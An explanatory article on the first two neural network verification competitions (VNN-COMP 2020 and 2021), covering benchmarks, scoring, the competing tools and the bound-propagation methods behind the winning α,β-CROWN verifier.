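# VNN-COMP 2020 and 2021: The First Two International Competitions for Verifying Neural Networks

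## What does it mean to verify a neural network, and what did the 2020 competition do?

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) is a yearly contest between programs that try to prove facts about neural networks. Each program receives a network and a property the network should have, and must either prove the property or find an input that violates it. The first competition, in 2020, was a trial run without a ranking. The 2021 competition scored the programs with points, and α,β-CROWN won.

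A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph or the readings of an aircraft's sensors, into another, often one score for each possible answer. Training adjusts the network's many internal numbers until it does its job. Engineers mostly judge a network by running it on examples kept out of training. But changing an image too slightly for a person to notice can flip the network's answer, and no practical set of test images covers every such change. Verification tries to cover them all with a proof about a whole region of inputs.

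Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023) point out in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* that dozens of papers on neural network verification appear every year, many with a new method and new test problems. Researchers can tune a method to the problems they pick, so people who want to use a verifier have a hard time telling which one to choose. The competition's founders hoped to make that choice easier.

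### The verification problem

Brix and colleagues define the problem with a network N and two sets. The pre-condition φ is the set of inputs in question, and the post-condition ψ is the set of acceptable outputs. The property holds if

for every input x in φ, the output N(x) lies in ψ.

Tools usually search for a counterexample, which is an input x in φ whose output N(x) falls outside ψ. An instance here consists of one network, one property and one time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. The field borrows its labels from solvers for logical formulas. An instance is SAT (satisfiable) if a counterexample exists and UNSAT (unsatisfiable) if none does, so UNSAT means the property holds.

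One counterexample is enough to prove SAT, and anyone can check it by running the network. UNSAT means that no input in φ is a counterexample, and there are usually far too many inputs to try them all. Adversarial attacks are programs that search for a counterexample by changing an input step by step towards a wrong answer. They often find one quickly, but a failed attack doesn't prove UNSAT, because the search may have missed a counterexample.

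A verifier is sound if it never reports that a property holds when the property is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every instance it supports. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound, but it is harder to be sound and still reach an answer.

### Robust images and approaching aircraft

The most common property is local robustness. For an image x that the network correctly puts in class t, the pre-condition is the set of all images x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, meaning that no pixel value changes by more than a small amount ε. The post-condition requires the score for t to stay above the score for every other class. With ten classes, an image in this set is a counterexample if any of the other nine classes scores at least as high as t, so a tool can run nine separate searches. A proof for one image does not establish robustness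 for another, so benchmarks check many images.

Another kind of property comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Bak (2020) explains in *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* that its designers used neural networks to replace a lookup table of several gigabytes. The system has 45 networks, each with 300 neurons across six layers. Each network takes five numbers as input: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five possible pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

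One of the standard ACAS Xu properties requires the network to advise a turn whenever the other aircraft is straight ahead and closing in. The distance must be between 1,500 and 1,800, the direction within 0.06 radians of dead ahead, and the relative heading at least 3.1 radians, where π would be exactly head-on. The aircraft's own speed must be at least 980 and the intruder's at least 960. A counterexample is any input within these ranges for which "clear of conflict" gets the lowest score. The rule can be stated without a labelled example, and it resembles a safety requirement much more than robustness around a photograph does.

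### Why 300 neurons are already a lot

Most of the networks in the competition use the activation function ReLU, max(x, 0), which passes a positive input on unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Once the sign of every neuron's input is fixed, the whole network reduces to a linear function, and linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, can determine whether a bad output is reachable. But each neuron can double the number of cases, so a network the size of one from ACAS Xu could require checking 2^300 of them, about 2 × 10^90. Bak notes that the problem is NP-complete, which in practice means that every known method takes exponential time on the worst instances.

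Typical instances are easier. Over a small region of network inputs, many neurons have an input that stays positive or stays negative, and a tool that can prove this for a neuron does not need to split it into two cases. The tool only has to split the unstable neurons, whose input might be positive or negative. With N unstable neurons there are at most 2^N cases, as *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) explains in its completeness proof.

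Instead of immediately splitting an unstable neuron, the tool can replace its ReLU with a simpler, larger shape that is certain to contain the true values. The usual choice is a triangle around the bent ReLU line. If the neuron's input ranges from −1 to 2, the triangle allows any output from 0 to 2/3 at input 0, where the true output is 0. If the network can't reach a bad output even with these extra values, the property holds. Otherwise the question stays open, because the bad output may be reachable only through the extra values.

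Relaxation by itself is therefore sound but incomplete. Complete tools combine it with splitting, in a method called branch and bound. They compute a loose bound for the whole problem and, if it is too weak to decide the question, divide the problem into cases and bound each one. Bak remarks that neither splitting nor relaxing is always better, and verifiers differ largely in how they combine the two.

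### A competition without a ranking

Changliu Liu of Carnegie Mellon University and Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt University organised the first competition and sought participants in February 2020. In *VNN-COMP 2020 Call for Participation*, sent to a mailing list, Johnson (2020) promised a "friendly" competition with no rankings, "given the infancy of the area". The organisers mainly wanted to share and standardise test problems, and to learn which methods worked on which problems. They hoped to compare methods better "eventually". They would also consider an award for the best results if they found a sponsor, with the community helping to choose the winner.

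The competition had precedents. ARCH-COMP is a friendly competition for tools that verify systems mixing continuous motion with discrete switching, and SV-COMP is the equivalent for ordinary software. SMT-LIB is a shared input language and problem collection for logic solvers, and Johnson credited such standardisation with advances in other fields. The hope was that VNN-LIB, then a young initiative, would bring similar advances to neural network verification. Participants did not have to use the standard formats until 2021.

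The organisers planned to finalise the categories by the end of March, the benchmarks by the end of April and the results by the end of June, then present everything in Los Angeles at a workshop of the Computer-Aided Verification conference. In May, because of the pandemic, they announced on the workshop's page, VNN20 (2020), that both events would go online, and they later moved the workshop to 21 July. The live session lasted two hours, with 25 minutes set aside in the VNN programme for the competition report, the discussion and future plans.

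### Eight tools and five benchmarks

Before the pandemic, eighteen participants had intended to enter, and Bak lists them by name. Eight tools took part in the end.

| Tool | Institution | Main approach |
|---|---|---|
| ERAN | ETH Zurich, University of Illinois | Computes guaranteed enclosures layer by layer, with help from optimisation solvers |
| MIPVerify | MIT | Turns the question into a mixed-integer program, with a 0-or-1 variable for the side each unstable ReLU is on |
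| nnenum | Stony Brook | Enumerates ReLU cases, with relaxations to keep their number down |
| NNV | Vanderbilt | Passes whole sets of inputs through the layers |
| OVAL | Oxford | Branch and bound, with a trained network to choose the splits |
| PeregriNN | University of California | Searches with the help of the geometry of the network's linear regions |
| Venus | Imperial College London | Mixed-integer programming |
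| VeriNet | Imperial College London | Passes symbolic bounds through the layers, with branch and bound |

Ten tools dropped out, so the 2020 results are an incomplete guide to the state of the art, which matters when comparing them with the 2021 results. Four of the ten (Neurify, ReluVal, CROWN-IBP and auto_LiRPA) came wholly or partly from Columbia, UCLA and Northeastern. Researchers at those universities and Carnegie Mellon entered α,β-CROWN in 2021.

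The organisers sorted the five benchmarks into three categories. Two benchmarks used fully connected ReLU networks, in which every neuron feeds every neuron of the next layer. One was ACAS Xu and the other used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. SAIL (2020), the Imperial College group behind Venus and VeriNet, supplied three of the MNIST networks. Another MNIST benchmark used fully connected networks with sigmoid and tanh activations. These are smooth curves, so a verifier cannot split a neuron into two linear pieces as it can with ReLU. The last two benchmarks used convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

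Four of the five benchmarks were about image classifiers. All the networks were small even for 2020, with at most eight layers and 855,600 parameters. Only one of the eight entries took part in all three categories. On average a tool ran on three of the five benchmarks, and some ran on two, so the total number of instances a tool solved would have depended as much on how many benchmarks it ran on as on how well it did on them.

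### What the 2020 timings can support

The organisers left the 2020 report as a shared document on the writing platform Overleaf, as the VNN-COMP website's list of past reports shows. Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021) wrote a formal report on the 2021 competition, *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, and Brix and colleagues later summarised the 2020, 2021 and 2022 competitions together.

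In 2020, each team ran its own tool on its own hardware. The machines had between 4 and 40 CPUs and between 16 and 756 gigabytes of memory, and Brix and colleagues call the results incomparable. The results can't be used to rank the tools, but some of the figures are still informative.

The clearest case is ACAS Xu, a benchmark of 186 instances for which six tools submitted results. In the 2017 paper that introduced these problems, running times ranged from seconds to days, and some instances went unsolved. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) still used a limit of 20 hours per query in its experiments. In the notes to *nnenum*, Bak reports that his tool verified every ACAS Xu instance in 2020 in under ten seconds each, and that no other tool verified them all. Going from a day to ten seconds is a speedup of more than 8,000 times, which a larger computer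 does not explain. Being the only tool to finish is weaker evidence, because a rival that narrowly ran out of time might have finished on a faster machine.

Later papers reproduce some of the competition's figures for the CIFAR-10 networks. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) gives the share of instances that three tools failed to settle within five minutes, and the processor each tool ran on. The two right-hand columns are for pixel changes of up to 2/255 and 8/255 of the full brightness range.

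| Tool | Processor | Timed out, 2/255 | Timed out, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | 8 cores, 3.6 GHz | 23.2% | 33.9% |
| ERAN | 10 cores | 28.1% | 41.1% |
| nnenum | 40 cores, 2.4 GHz | 29.3% | 39.3% |

VeriNet had the fewest timeouts despite having the fewest cores, so its lead did not come from the number of cores. Its cores did run at a higher clock speed than nnenum's, but how much that helped depends on how well each program spreads its work across cores. ERAN and nnenum rank in a different order in each of the two columns, with gaps of one or two percentage points. Gaps that small mean very little when the programs ran on different machines.

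Another set of CIFAR-10 results would make it hard to rank the tools even if they had run on equal hardware. It covers three networks, called Base, Wide and Deep, with 100 properties each and a one-hour limit. According to the figures that Wang and colleagues take from the 2020 report, ERAN left 5 of the Base properties unsettled and averaged 806 seconds, while OVAL left 16 unsettled and averaged 662 seconds. On Deep, ERAN settled every property and averaged 546 seconds, while OVAL left one unsettled and averaged 95 seconds. Which tool did better depends on how much extra time is acceptable for settling one more property, and the 2020 competition had no rule for that.

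It is a little unclear what hardware the teams used in 2020. Brix and colleagues write that all teams used only CPUs, whereas Wang and colleagues describe OVAL's entry as using a bounding method that runs on graphics processors (GPUs).

Although VNN-COMP 2020 named no winners, people still ranked the tools informally. SAIL reported in July 2020 that the toolkits had not been ranked, but also placed both of its own among the top performers on several benchmarks. De Palma and colleagues called nnenum and VeriNet the two best performers when they reproduced the timeouts above. A 2021 workshop abstract by Wang and colleagues claimed that β-CROWN, the method behind the tool that won in 2021, was at least three times faster than the "winners" of VNN-COMP 2020. The comparison set new runs against times that other teams had measured on their own machines, so part of the speed-up may be due to the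 hardware. The full paper is worded more carefully and simply calls OVAL "a strong verifier".

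## How did the 2021 competition turn test runs into one overall score?

For 2021 the organisers asked for entries in standard file formats, ran every tool themselves on rented machines of about the same price, and gave points for each answer. Bak and colleagues describe a timetable of about seven months, starting in January. The organisers invited participants in February, who discussed the rules publicly on GitHub and settled them in March. Teams proposed benchmarks in April and May, and everyone met online on 1 June to agree on the rules and benchmarks. Twelve teams submitted tools by the end of June. The organisers spent two weeks running them and presented the results on 19 July at a workshop of the Computer-Aided Verification conference.

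Each team could propose one benchmark. Teams could see sample instances in advance and tune their tools for each benchmark. The organisers encouraged proposers to supply a script that would generate new random instances for the final run, to make it harder to tune tools to particular instances.

Teams also had to write scripts that installed and ran their tools. Brix and colleagues recall that organisers and teams exchanged messages to debug many of the installations. Each team then reviewed its own results, and the organisers sometimes reran a benchmark that had not come out as expected. The reviews kept tools from losing points because of a faulty installation, but they also mean that the final figures do not all come from a single blind run. All three organisers also had a stake in the contest, since Bak entered nnenum, Johnson was on the NNV team, and Liu was on the team behind a new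 entry, NV.jl. The organisers published the benchmarks, scripts and detailed logs, so anyone can recompute the scores.

### Networks and properties as files

Each instance came with two files. The ONNX file held the network, with its layers and parameters. The VNN-LIB file held the property, as a list of constraints in which X0, X1 and so on stand for the network's inputs and Y0, Y1 and so on for its outputs. The constraints in a very small file could look like this:

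```
(assert (>= X0 0.2))
(assert (<= X0 0.4))
(assert (<= Y0 Y1))
```

These lines describe a counterexample, an input between 0.2 and 0.4 that makes the first output no larger than the second. "Unsatisfiable" therefore means that the first output is larger over the whole range, so the property holds.

For the ACAS Xu rule about an aircraft straight ahead, the file would give the five input ranges and the outcome the rule forbids, which is "clear of conflict" having the lowest score. A robustness file has one condition for each wrong class that might win, joined with "or". In 2021 a tool had to report its answer but not the counterexample, so the organisers needed another way to judge conflicting answers.

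The shared format did not remove every difference between the tools. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the first version of VNN-LIB had no precise syntax, and that developers built incompatible variants of it. The format also did not specify whether a tool should treat the network's numbers as exact or as the rounded numbers a computer uses, which can change the answer when two outputs are almost equal. According to the notes in the VNN-COMP results repository, the organisers removed the 2021 results of RPM, a tool from Stanford, on one benchmark after a bug in reading the VNN-LIB files was found. A version with a formal grammar came only in December 2025, announced in Daggitt's (2025) *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*.

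### Eight scored benchmarks

The time limits for all instances in a benchmark could total at most six hours. A proposer could split that into six instances of one hour each, or 100 instances of 3.6 minutes. ACAS Xu used nearly all of it, with 186 instances of 116 seconds.

| Benchmark | Application | Networks | Proposer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Aircraft collision avoidance | Fully connected, ReLU | None named; also used in 2020 | Ten properties of the advice given to pilots |
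| cifar10_resnet | Colour photographs | Residual, ReLU | α,β-CROWN | Robustness of networks with connections that skip layers |
| eran | Handwritten digits | Fully connected, ReLU or sigmoid | ERAN | Effect of the activation function |
| marabou-cifar10 | Colour photographs | Convolutional, ReLU | Marabou | Whether a small change can produce one particular wrong class |
| mnistfc | Handwritten digits | Fully connected, ReLU | VeriNet | Robustness at depths of two, four and six layers |
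| nn4sys | Database indexing | Sparse, fully connected, ReLU | NV.jl | Limits on the error of a predicted position |
| oval21 | Colour photographs | Convolutional, ReLU | OVAL | Robustness at a radius chosen for each image |
| verivital | Handwritten digits | Convolutional, with pooling | VeriVITAL, the group behind NNV | Layers that reduce each patch of an image to its average or maximum |

Six of the eight benchmarks tested the robustness of image classifiers. The new application was nn4sys, whose networks predict where a given key is stored in a database. These networks can return any position for a key that isn't in the database, so the properties limit how far off the prediction may be over whole ranges of keys.

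The eran benchmark is less useful for its stated purpose than it looks, because its two networks differ in more than their activation functions. The ReLU network has eight hidden layers and is tested with pixel changes of up to 0.015, while the sigmoid network has six and is tested with changes of up to 0.012. If a tool proves more properties on one network, the reason could be the activation function, the depth or the size of the allowed pixel changes.

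### Making the instances hard enough

The radius ε largely determines how hard a robustness instance is. If ε is very small, every tool proves the property immediately, and if it is large, a simple attack finds a counterexample. Most proposers picked one or two radii for each network and used them for all images.

The α,β-CROWN team tested its two residual networks before choosing how much the input images could change. On the larger network, with changes of up to 2/255, an adversarial attack failed to change the answer for 61.41% of the test images, but CROWN, a simple form of bound propagation, could prove robustness for only 0.24%. At 1/255 the figures were 69.75% and 23.28%, and the team chose this smaller limit for the network. It also dropped every image on which the attack succeeded, so "holds" was the likely answer for most of the remaining instances. Brix and colleagues warn about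 benchmarks without counterexamples, because a tool could answer "holds" every time and nobody could show that it was unsound.

The OVAL team chose a separate radius for each image. It took ten correctly classified images for each of three networks and, for each image, ran two searches over radii from 0 to 16/255. One looked for the largest radius at which an attack still failed, the other for the smallest radius at which a quick bounding method could no longer prove robustness. With ε_lb for the smaller of the two results and ε_ub for the larger, the team set

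ε = ⅓ ε_lb + ⅔ ε_ub.

Suppose the quick proof fails from 2/255 upwards and the attack fails up to 5/255. The radius is then 4/255, where neither method settles the question and a tool has to do more work. Choosing the radius this way keeps trivial instances out of the benchmark. But because each image has its own radius, the share of oval21 properties a tool proves is a poor measure of how robust the networks are.

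### How large were the networks?

The "Largest NN" column in the 2021 report ranges from 46.3k for verivital to 336.5M for nn4sys. These values appear to be file sizes, not parameter counts. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,300 parameters, which take up 53 kilobytes at four bytes each, close to the 54.6k listed for it.

Brix and colleagues give the actual maximum as 42,059,431 parameters in 2021, against 855,600 in 2020. At eight bytes each, 42 million parameters take up 336.5 megabytes, which matches the nn4sys entry. The 49-fold increase comes from this one benchmark, whose networks consist mostly of zeros. ONNX could not store them compactly, and one of the files shrinks from 194.2 to 1.79 megabytes when zipped. Judging by their file sizes, the other scored networks had at most about half a million parameters, no more than the largest of 2020.

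A ninth benchmark, cifar2020, did not count towards the score. It combined two CIFAR-10 networks from the 2020 competition with a larger new one, to show the field's progress over the year. It would also have broken the six-hour rule. α,β-CROWN settled 190 of its instances, so it had at least that many, and their five-minute limits add up to almost 16 hours.

### Two machines for three dollars an hour

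The organisers rented the machines from Amazon Web Services and let each team choose between two types.

| Machine | Virtual CPUs | Memory | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| r5.12xlarge | 48 | 384 GB | None |
| p3.2xlarge | 8 | 61 GB | V100 with 16 GB |

Teams could choose a machine with a GPU or one with six times as many CPUs, and both cost about three dollars an hour. A GPU performs many similar calculations at once, which suits tools that compute bounds for thousands of cases. Several teams told the organisers that their tools would run faster with a strong CPU and a strong GPU together. The ERAN team reported that the GPU machine's weaker CPU limited its tool's performance.

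Running tools on machines of equal cost gives a reasonable comparison for someone who has to pay for verification. It is less useful for comparing algorithms, because a tool's result also depends on how well its developers adapted it to one of these two machines.

### Points for answers and for speed

A tool received points for each instance as follows.

| Result | Points |
|---|---|
| Correctly reports that the property holds | 10 |
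| Correctly reports a violation that random tests and a simple attack miss | 10 |
| Correctly reports a violation that random tests or a simple attack also find | 1 |
| Wrong answer | −100 |
| No answer within the time limit | 0 |
| Fastest correct answer | 2 extra |
| Second-fastest correct answer | 1 extra |

The penalty discourages guessing. A tool that can't determine whether a property holds could still report that it does, but without a time bonus, such guesses gain points on average only if they are right more than 10 times out of 11. Easy violations earn only one point, so a tool can't get a high score from attacks that need no verification.

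Before comparing speeds, the organisers subtracted each tool's overhead from its times. Loading a software library and getting access to a GPU can take about five seconds, while some ACAS Xu instances take less than one second to verify. To measure the overhead, the organisers ran each tool on trivial networks as well and took its shortest time on any instance. The overhead was 0.2 seconds for Marabou, 1.0 for nnenum, 6.1 for α,β-CROWN and 52.2 for RPM. ERAN started up faster without its GPU, so the organisers published scores for two ways of measuring overhead, and the choice affected third place.

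After the subtraction, any time below one second counted as one second, and two times within 0.2 seconds of each other counted as equal, so several tools could share the bonus for the fastest answer.

Bak and colleagues work through one instance, ACAS Xu network 4-2 with property 2. The raw time for nnenum was 7.37 seconds, or 6.4 seconds after the subtraction.

| Tool | Time after subtraction | Points |
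|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 6.4 s | 12 |
| Venus | 10.5 s | 11 |
| VeriNet | 41.1 s | 10 |
| OVAL | 62.5 s | 10 |
| α,β-CROWN | 64.8 s | 10 |

All five tools reported that the property holds. Six others ran out of time and received no points. α,β-CROWN took ten times as long as nnenum but got only two points fewer, so a tool's score on a single instance depends far more on finding the answer than on speed.

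### From points to percentages

To combine the benchmarks, the organisers converted each tool's points on a benchmark to a percentage of the best tool's points on that benchmark. On ACAS Xu, nnenum had the most points, 1,910, so it scored 100%. α,β-CROWN had 1,732 points, so it scored 90.7%.

That gap is entirely due to speed. Both tools settled 185 of the 186 instances, 138 as holding and 47 as violated. The published scores add up exactly if 28 of the violations were easy ones, worth one point and no time bonus. In that case, each tool earned 1,598 points for its answers. nnenum earned another 312 points for being fastest or tied for fastest 155 times, while α,β-CROWN earned 134 for doing so 67 times. These small bonuses added up to more than nine percentage points on a benchmark that several tools could almost completely solve. They also depended on the overhead measurement, which Brix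 and colleagues call flawed and noisy, and an error of half a second could decide which tool counted as fastest on an easy instance. The time bonus has since been dropped, but *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still lists the six-hour cap and the same percentage calculation among the rules.

The overall score was the sum of the percentages on the eight scored benchmarks, so the maximum was 800. Every benchmark had the same weight, however many instances it contained. Ten points on ACAS Xu added about half a point to the overall score. Ten points on oval21, which had 30 instances and a top score of 164, added about six. One more proof on oval21 could make up for a dozen missing proofs on ACAS Xu.

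A tool could also score 100% on a benchmark without solving every instance. The best tool on oval21 solved 14 of the 30 instances and received 100%.

The organisers counted a negative benchmark total as zero. NV.jl finished ACAS Xu with −23 points because its wrong answers lost it more points than its 54 correct answers gained, so it received 0%. A tool that did not enter a benchmark also received 0%, so wrong answers could lose a tool its whole score on one benchmark without reducing its scores on the others.

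Adding up the percentages favours tools that can handle many kinds of network. A tool that won ACAS Xu and entered nothing else would finish with 100 points out of 800. Brix and colleagues consider the incentive to support more networks valuable, but they worry that it discourages new teams, who would have to support every layer type and activation function before they could place well.

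## Which tools took part in 2021, and how did α,β-CROWN work?

Six of the eight tools from 2020 took part again in 2021, along with six new ones. Bak and colleagues list the teams, machines and outside solvers. The solvers are general-purpose optimisation programs, such as Gurobi, that some tools call for part of the work.

| Tool | Team | Main method | Machine | Outside solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
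| α,β-CROWN | Carnegie Mellon, Northeastern, Columbia, UCLA | Bound propagation with branch and bound | GPU | Gurobi |
| OVAL | Oxford | Bound propagation with branch and bound | GPU | None |
| VeriNet | Imperial College London | Bound propagation with branch and bound | CPU | Xpress |
| Debona | RWTH Aachen | Bound propagation with branch and bound | CPU | Gurobi |
| ERAN | ETH Zurich, University of Illinois | Abstract interpretation with linear and mixed-integer programming | GPU | Gurobi |
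| Marabou | Hebrew University, Stanford, Amazon Web Services, NRI Secure | Constraint solving | CPU | Gurobi |
| Venus | Imperial College London | Mixed-integer programming | CPU | Gurobi |
| nnenum | Stony Brook | Exact and approximate sets | CPU | GLPK |
| NNV | Vanderbilt | Exact and approximate sets | CPU | MATLAB |
| RPM | Stanford | Exact sets | CPU | None |
| NV.jl | Carnegie Mellon, Northeastern | Several published algorithms | CPU | None |
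| DNNF | University of Virginia | Counterexample search only | CPU | None |

α,β-CROWN, OVAL, VeriNet and Debona all pass bounds through the network's layers and turn to branch and bound when the result is too loose. OVAL switches between a fast bounding method and a tighter, slower one for harder properties. On networks with few inputs it can also split the input ranges instead of the neurons. When VeriNet chooses a neuron to split, it takes into account how much the split would tighten the approximations in later layers. Debona is a modified copy of VeriNet. VeriNet encloses each neuron's value between two parallel linear bounds, while Debona lets the two have different slopes, which can fit a ReLU more closely.

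ERAN uses abstract interpretation, a technique from software verification that replaces exact values with simpler sets certain to contain them. It is distinctive for relaxing several ReLUs together, which rules out some impossible combinations of values that a separate triangle for each neuron would allow.

ERAN also had the most protection against rounding errors. Rounding can make a calculated bound slightly too high, and a tool could then "prove" a false property. ERAN accounts for these errors in all its calculations except those done by the linear-programming solver. This takes four times as many operations and uses 64-bit numbers, which some GPUs process up to 16 times more slowly than 32-bit ones, so a calculation can become up to 64 times slower.

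Marabou and Venus encode the verification problem as a system of constraints whose solutions are counterexamples. Marabou ran two methods in parallel, using some CPUs to solve a mixed-integer program with Gurobi and the others to run a procedure that its developers had not yet published. Venus looks for dependencies between neurons. For example, if one ReLU can be active only when another is inactive, Venus can skip every case in which both are active.

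The remaining tools have less in common. NNV works with whole sets of inputs and can return every counterexample to a false property. nnenum starts with crude shapes that are quick to compute, then uses finer shapes and splitting when needed. RPM works backwards from the bad outputs to the inputs that produce them, one piece at a time, so it can stop as soon as it finds a bad input, but it could not spread this work over several CPUs. NV.jl is a collection of published algorithms in the programming language Julia, and its team added support for the competition's file formats. DNNF rewrites each property as a robustness problem and attacks it, so it can find violations but cannot prove that a property holds.

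The groups in the table overlap more than they appear to. CROWN, the method α,β-CROWN starts from, is mathematically equivalent to DeepPoly, which Marabou used to narrow the ranges of its variables. ERAN ran a GPU version of DeepPoly, and Debona's separate slopes are the same idea. So several teams had much the same basic bounds, and α,β-CROWN differed in what its team had added to them.

### Two lines around a ReLU

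α,β-CROWN combines three methods: CROWN from 2018, α-CROWN from 2020 and β-CROWN from 2021. Huan Zhang, one of the team's three lead members, worked on all of them. The tool is still in use. It won every VNN-COMP from 2021 to 2025, as Zhou, Chavez and colleagues note in *Clip-and-Verify*, and MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* explains how to run it from MATLAB.

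The tool first turns the property into a statement about a single number. For robustness, this number f is the score of the correct class minus the score of one wrong class. If f stays above zero for every allowed image, the network never picks that wrong class. The tool therefore needs a positive lower bound on f.

The difficulty lies in the unstable neurons. If a ReLU's input x lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, two straight lines enclose the output:

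αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over this range. The lower line runs through the origin, and its slope α can take any value from 0 to 1. This line never rises above the ReLU, because αx is at most x when x is positive and at most 0 when x is negative.

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, pass such lines backwards through the network. At the output, f is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. CROWN replaces each unstable ReLU in the sum with one of its lines, using the lower line where the weight is positive and the upper line where it is negative, so that the total can only go down. The input of each ReLU is in turn a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. CROWN substitutes that sum, collects the weights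 and repeats the step for the next layer back. In the end only the network's own inputs remain:

f(x) ≥ a·x + c,

where a holds one weight for each pixel and c is a constant. If each pixel of an image x₀ can change by at most ε, the smallest value of the right-hand side is

a·x₀ + c − ε‖a‖₁,

where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. This is the result of moving every pixel by ε in its most harmful direction, and computing it takes no solver.

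CROWN also needs l and u for every hidden neuron, which it computes by the same procedure, treating each neuron in turn as if it were the output. In 2018 this took about a minute on one CPU core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons. The method also works for smooth activations such as sigmoid and tanh, using different lines from those for ReLU.

### Finding a good α

Any α between 0 and 1 gives a correct bound, but some values give a much better one. The original CROWN sets α with a quick rule. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2020) instead adjusts α step by step to raise the bound, a method now known as α-CROWN.

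A network with one neuron is enough to see the difference. Let

y = 2·ReLU(x) − x + 0.1, for x between −1 and 1,

and suppose the tool has to prove that y is always positive. The ReLU has a positive weight, so CROWN puts αx in its place:

y ≥ 2αx − x + 0.1 = (2α − 1)x + 0.1.

With α = 0 the right-hand side is −x + 0.1, which falls to −0.9 at x = 1. With α = 1 it is x + 0.1, which falls to −0.9 at x = −1. Neither bound proves the property. With α = 0.5 the x terms cancel and the bound is 0.1, which proves the property and is also the true minimum of y.

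At α = 0, raising α by 0.01 raises the bound by 0.02, so an optimiser starting there would keep increasing α. Any value between 0.45 and 0.55 gives a positive bound, so it wouldn't have to reach exactly 0.5. A real network can have thousands of these slopes, and the software that trains neural networks can calculate how the bound changes with each of them. The optimiser can stop at any time, because a badly chosen α makes the bound looser but never wrong.

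This simple procedure can find tighter bounds than a linear-programming solver, even though the solver finds the best possible bound for a given set of triangles. The shape of each triangle depends on l and u, which must be constants in the linear program because the problem would no longer be linear if they were variables. In α-CROWN, the slopes in early layers also affect l and u in later layers, so the optimiser can shrink the later triangles while it improves the final bound. Xu and colleagues also report that their procedure can be ten to a hundred times faster than solving a linear program.

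### What β adds after a split

Sometimes even the best α leaves the bound below zero, and the tool has to split a neuron into its two cases. In the example above, one case is x ≥ 0, where the ReLU passes x on unchanged. Then y = x + 0.1, and its smallest value is 0.1. But plain bound propagation still uses the whole interval from −1 to 1, so it returns −0.9, the value of x + 0.1 at x = −1, which is outside this case.

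β-CROWN brings the condition x ≥ 0 into the bound with a multiplier β ≥ 0. Since βx can't be negative in this case, subtracting it can only lower the result:

y ≥ x + 0.1 − βx = (1 − β)x + 0.1.

With β = 1 the bound is 0.1 over the whole interval. In the case x ≤ 0, the ReLU returns zero, so y = −x + 0.1, and plain bound propagation again gives −0.9, this time at x = 1. Here βx can't be positive, so the tool adds it:

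y ≥ −x + 0.1 + βx = (β − 1)x + 0.1.

Again, β = 1 gives a bound of 0.1. The bound is positive in both cases, which proves the property. The tool finds β as it finds α, by following the gradient. Any β ≥ 0 gives a correct bound.

In this example the tool could have cut the interval in half at zero, but that usually isn't possible for a neuron deeper in a network. Suppose a neuron's input is x₁ − x₂, where x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1. The case x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 doesn't narrow either range, because each variable can still take every value from −1 to 1. If f = 2x₁ − x₂ in this case, plain bound propagation gives a lower bound of −3, at x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1, where the condition is false. Subtracting β(x₁ − x₂) with β = 1 leaves x₁, whose minimum of −1 is also the true minimum of f in this case.

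Linear-programming solvers can handle such conditions directly, so earlier branch-and-bound tools used them despite their slowness. Wang and colleagues prove that β-CROWN reaches the same bound as the linear program if α and β are optimal and l and u stay fixed.

The multiplier also lets β-CROWN discard impossible cases. After several splits, a case might require x + 0.5 to be negative at one neuron and x to be positive at another, which no x can satisfy. α-CROWN ignores these conditions and may never settle the case. Xu and colleagues therefore called a linear-programming solver when bound propagation stopped making progress, which in their experiments meant that 12,000 unsettled cases had accumulated. In β-CROWN, the two conditions add β(x + 0.5) − βx = 0.5β to the bound. The tool can increase β until the bound rises above zero, then discard the case.

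Wang and colleagues prove that branch and bound with β-CROWN is sound and complete for ReLU networks. They write that in practice the tool usually finishes or runs out of time before splitting every unstable neuron.

### GPUs, and a solver after all

Passing bounds backwards through a network is mostly matrix multiplication, which GPUs also do when training a network. Linear-programming solvers are hard to run in parallel on a GPU, and the earlier tools that relied on them split one case at a time. Wang and colleagues bounded up to 1,024 cases at a time on the three CIFAR-10 networks they took from the 2020 competition, with 20 gradient steps for α and β. On a larger residual network, they used batches of only eight.

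α,β-CROWN calculated l and u for every neuron once at the start and afterwards updated them only for the neurons it split, because recomputing them all in every case would have taken too long. This made each bound looser but let the program get through many more cases, which helped on most networks.

Although β-CROWN works without a solver, the competition entry used one on four of the eight scored benchmarks (mnistfc, eran, marabou-cifar10 and verivital). Gurobi first solved mixed-integer programs on the CPU to find the tightest possible l and u for as many neurons as time allowed. α-CROWN then bounded the remaining neurons on the GPU, and branch and bound with β-CROWN followed. The team found the solver helpful on some benchmarks even though the competition's GPU machine had a weak CPU. A good result on those four benchmarks therefore doesn't show how well β-CROWN works by itself.

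### How well did β-CROWN do in its own paper?

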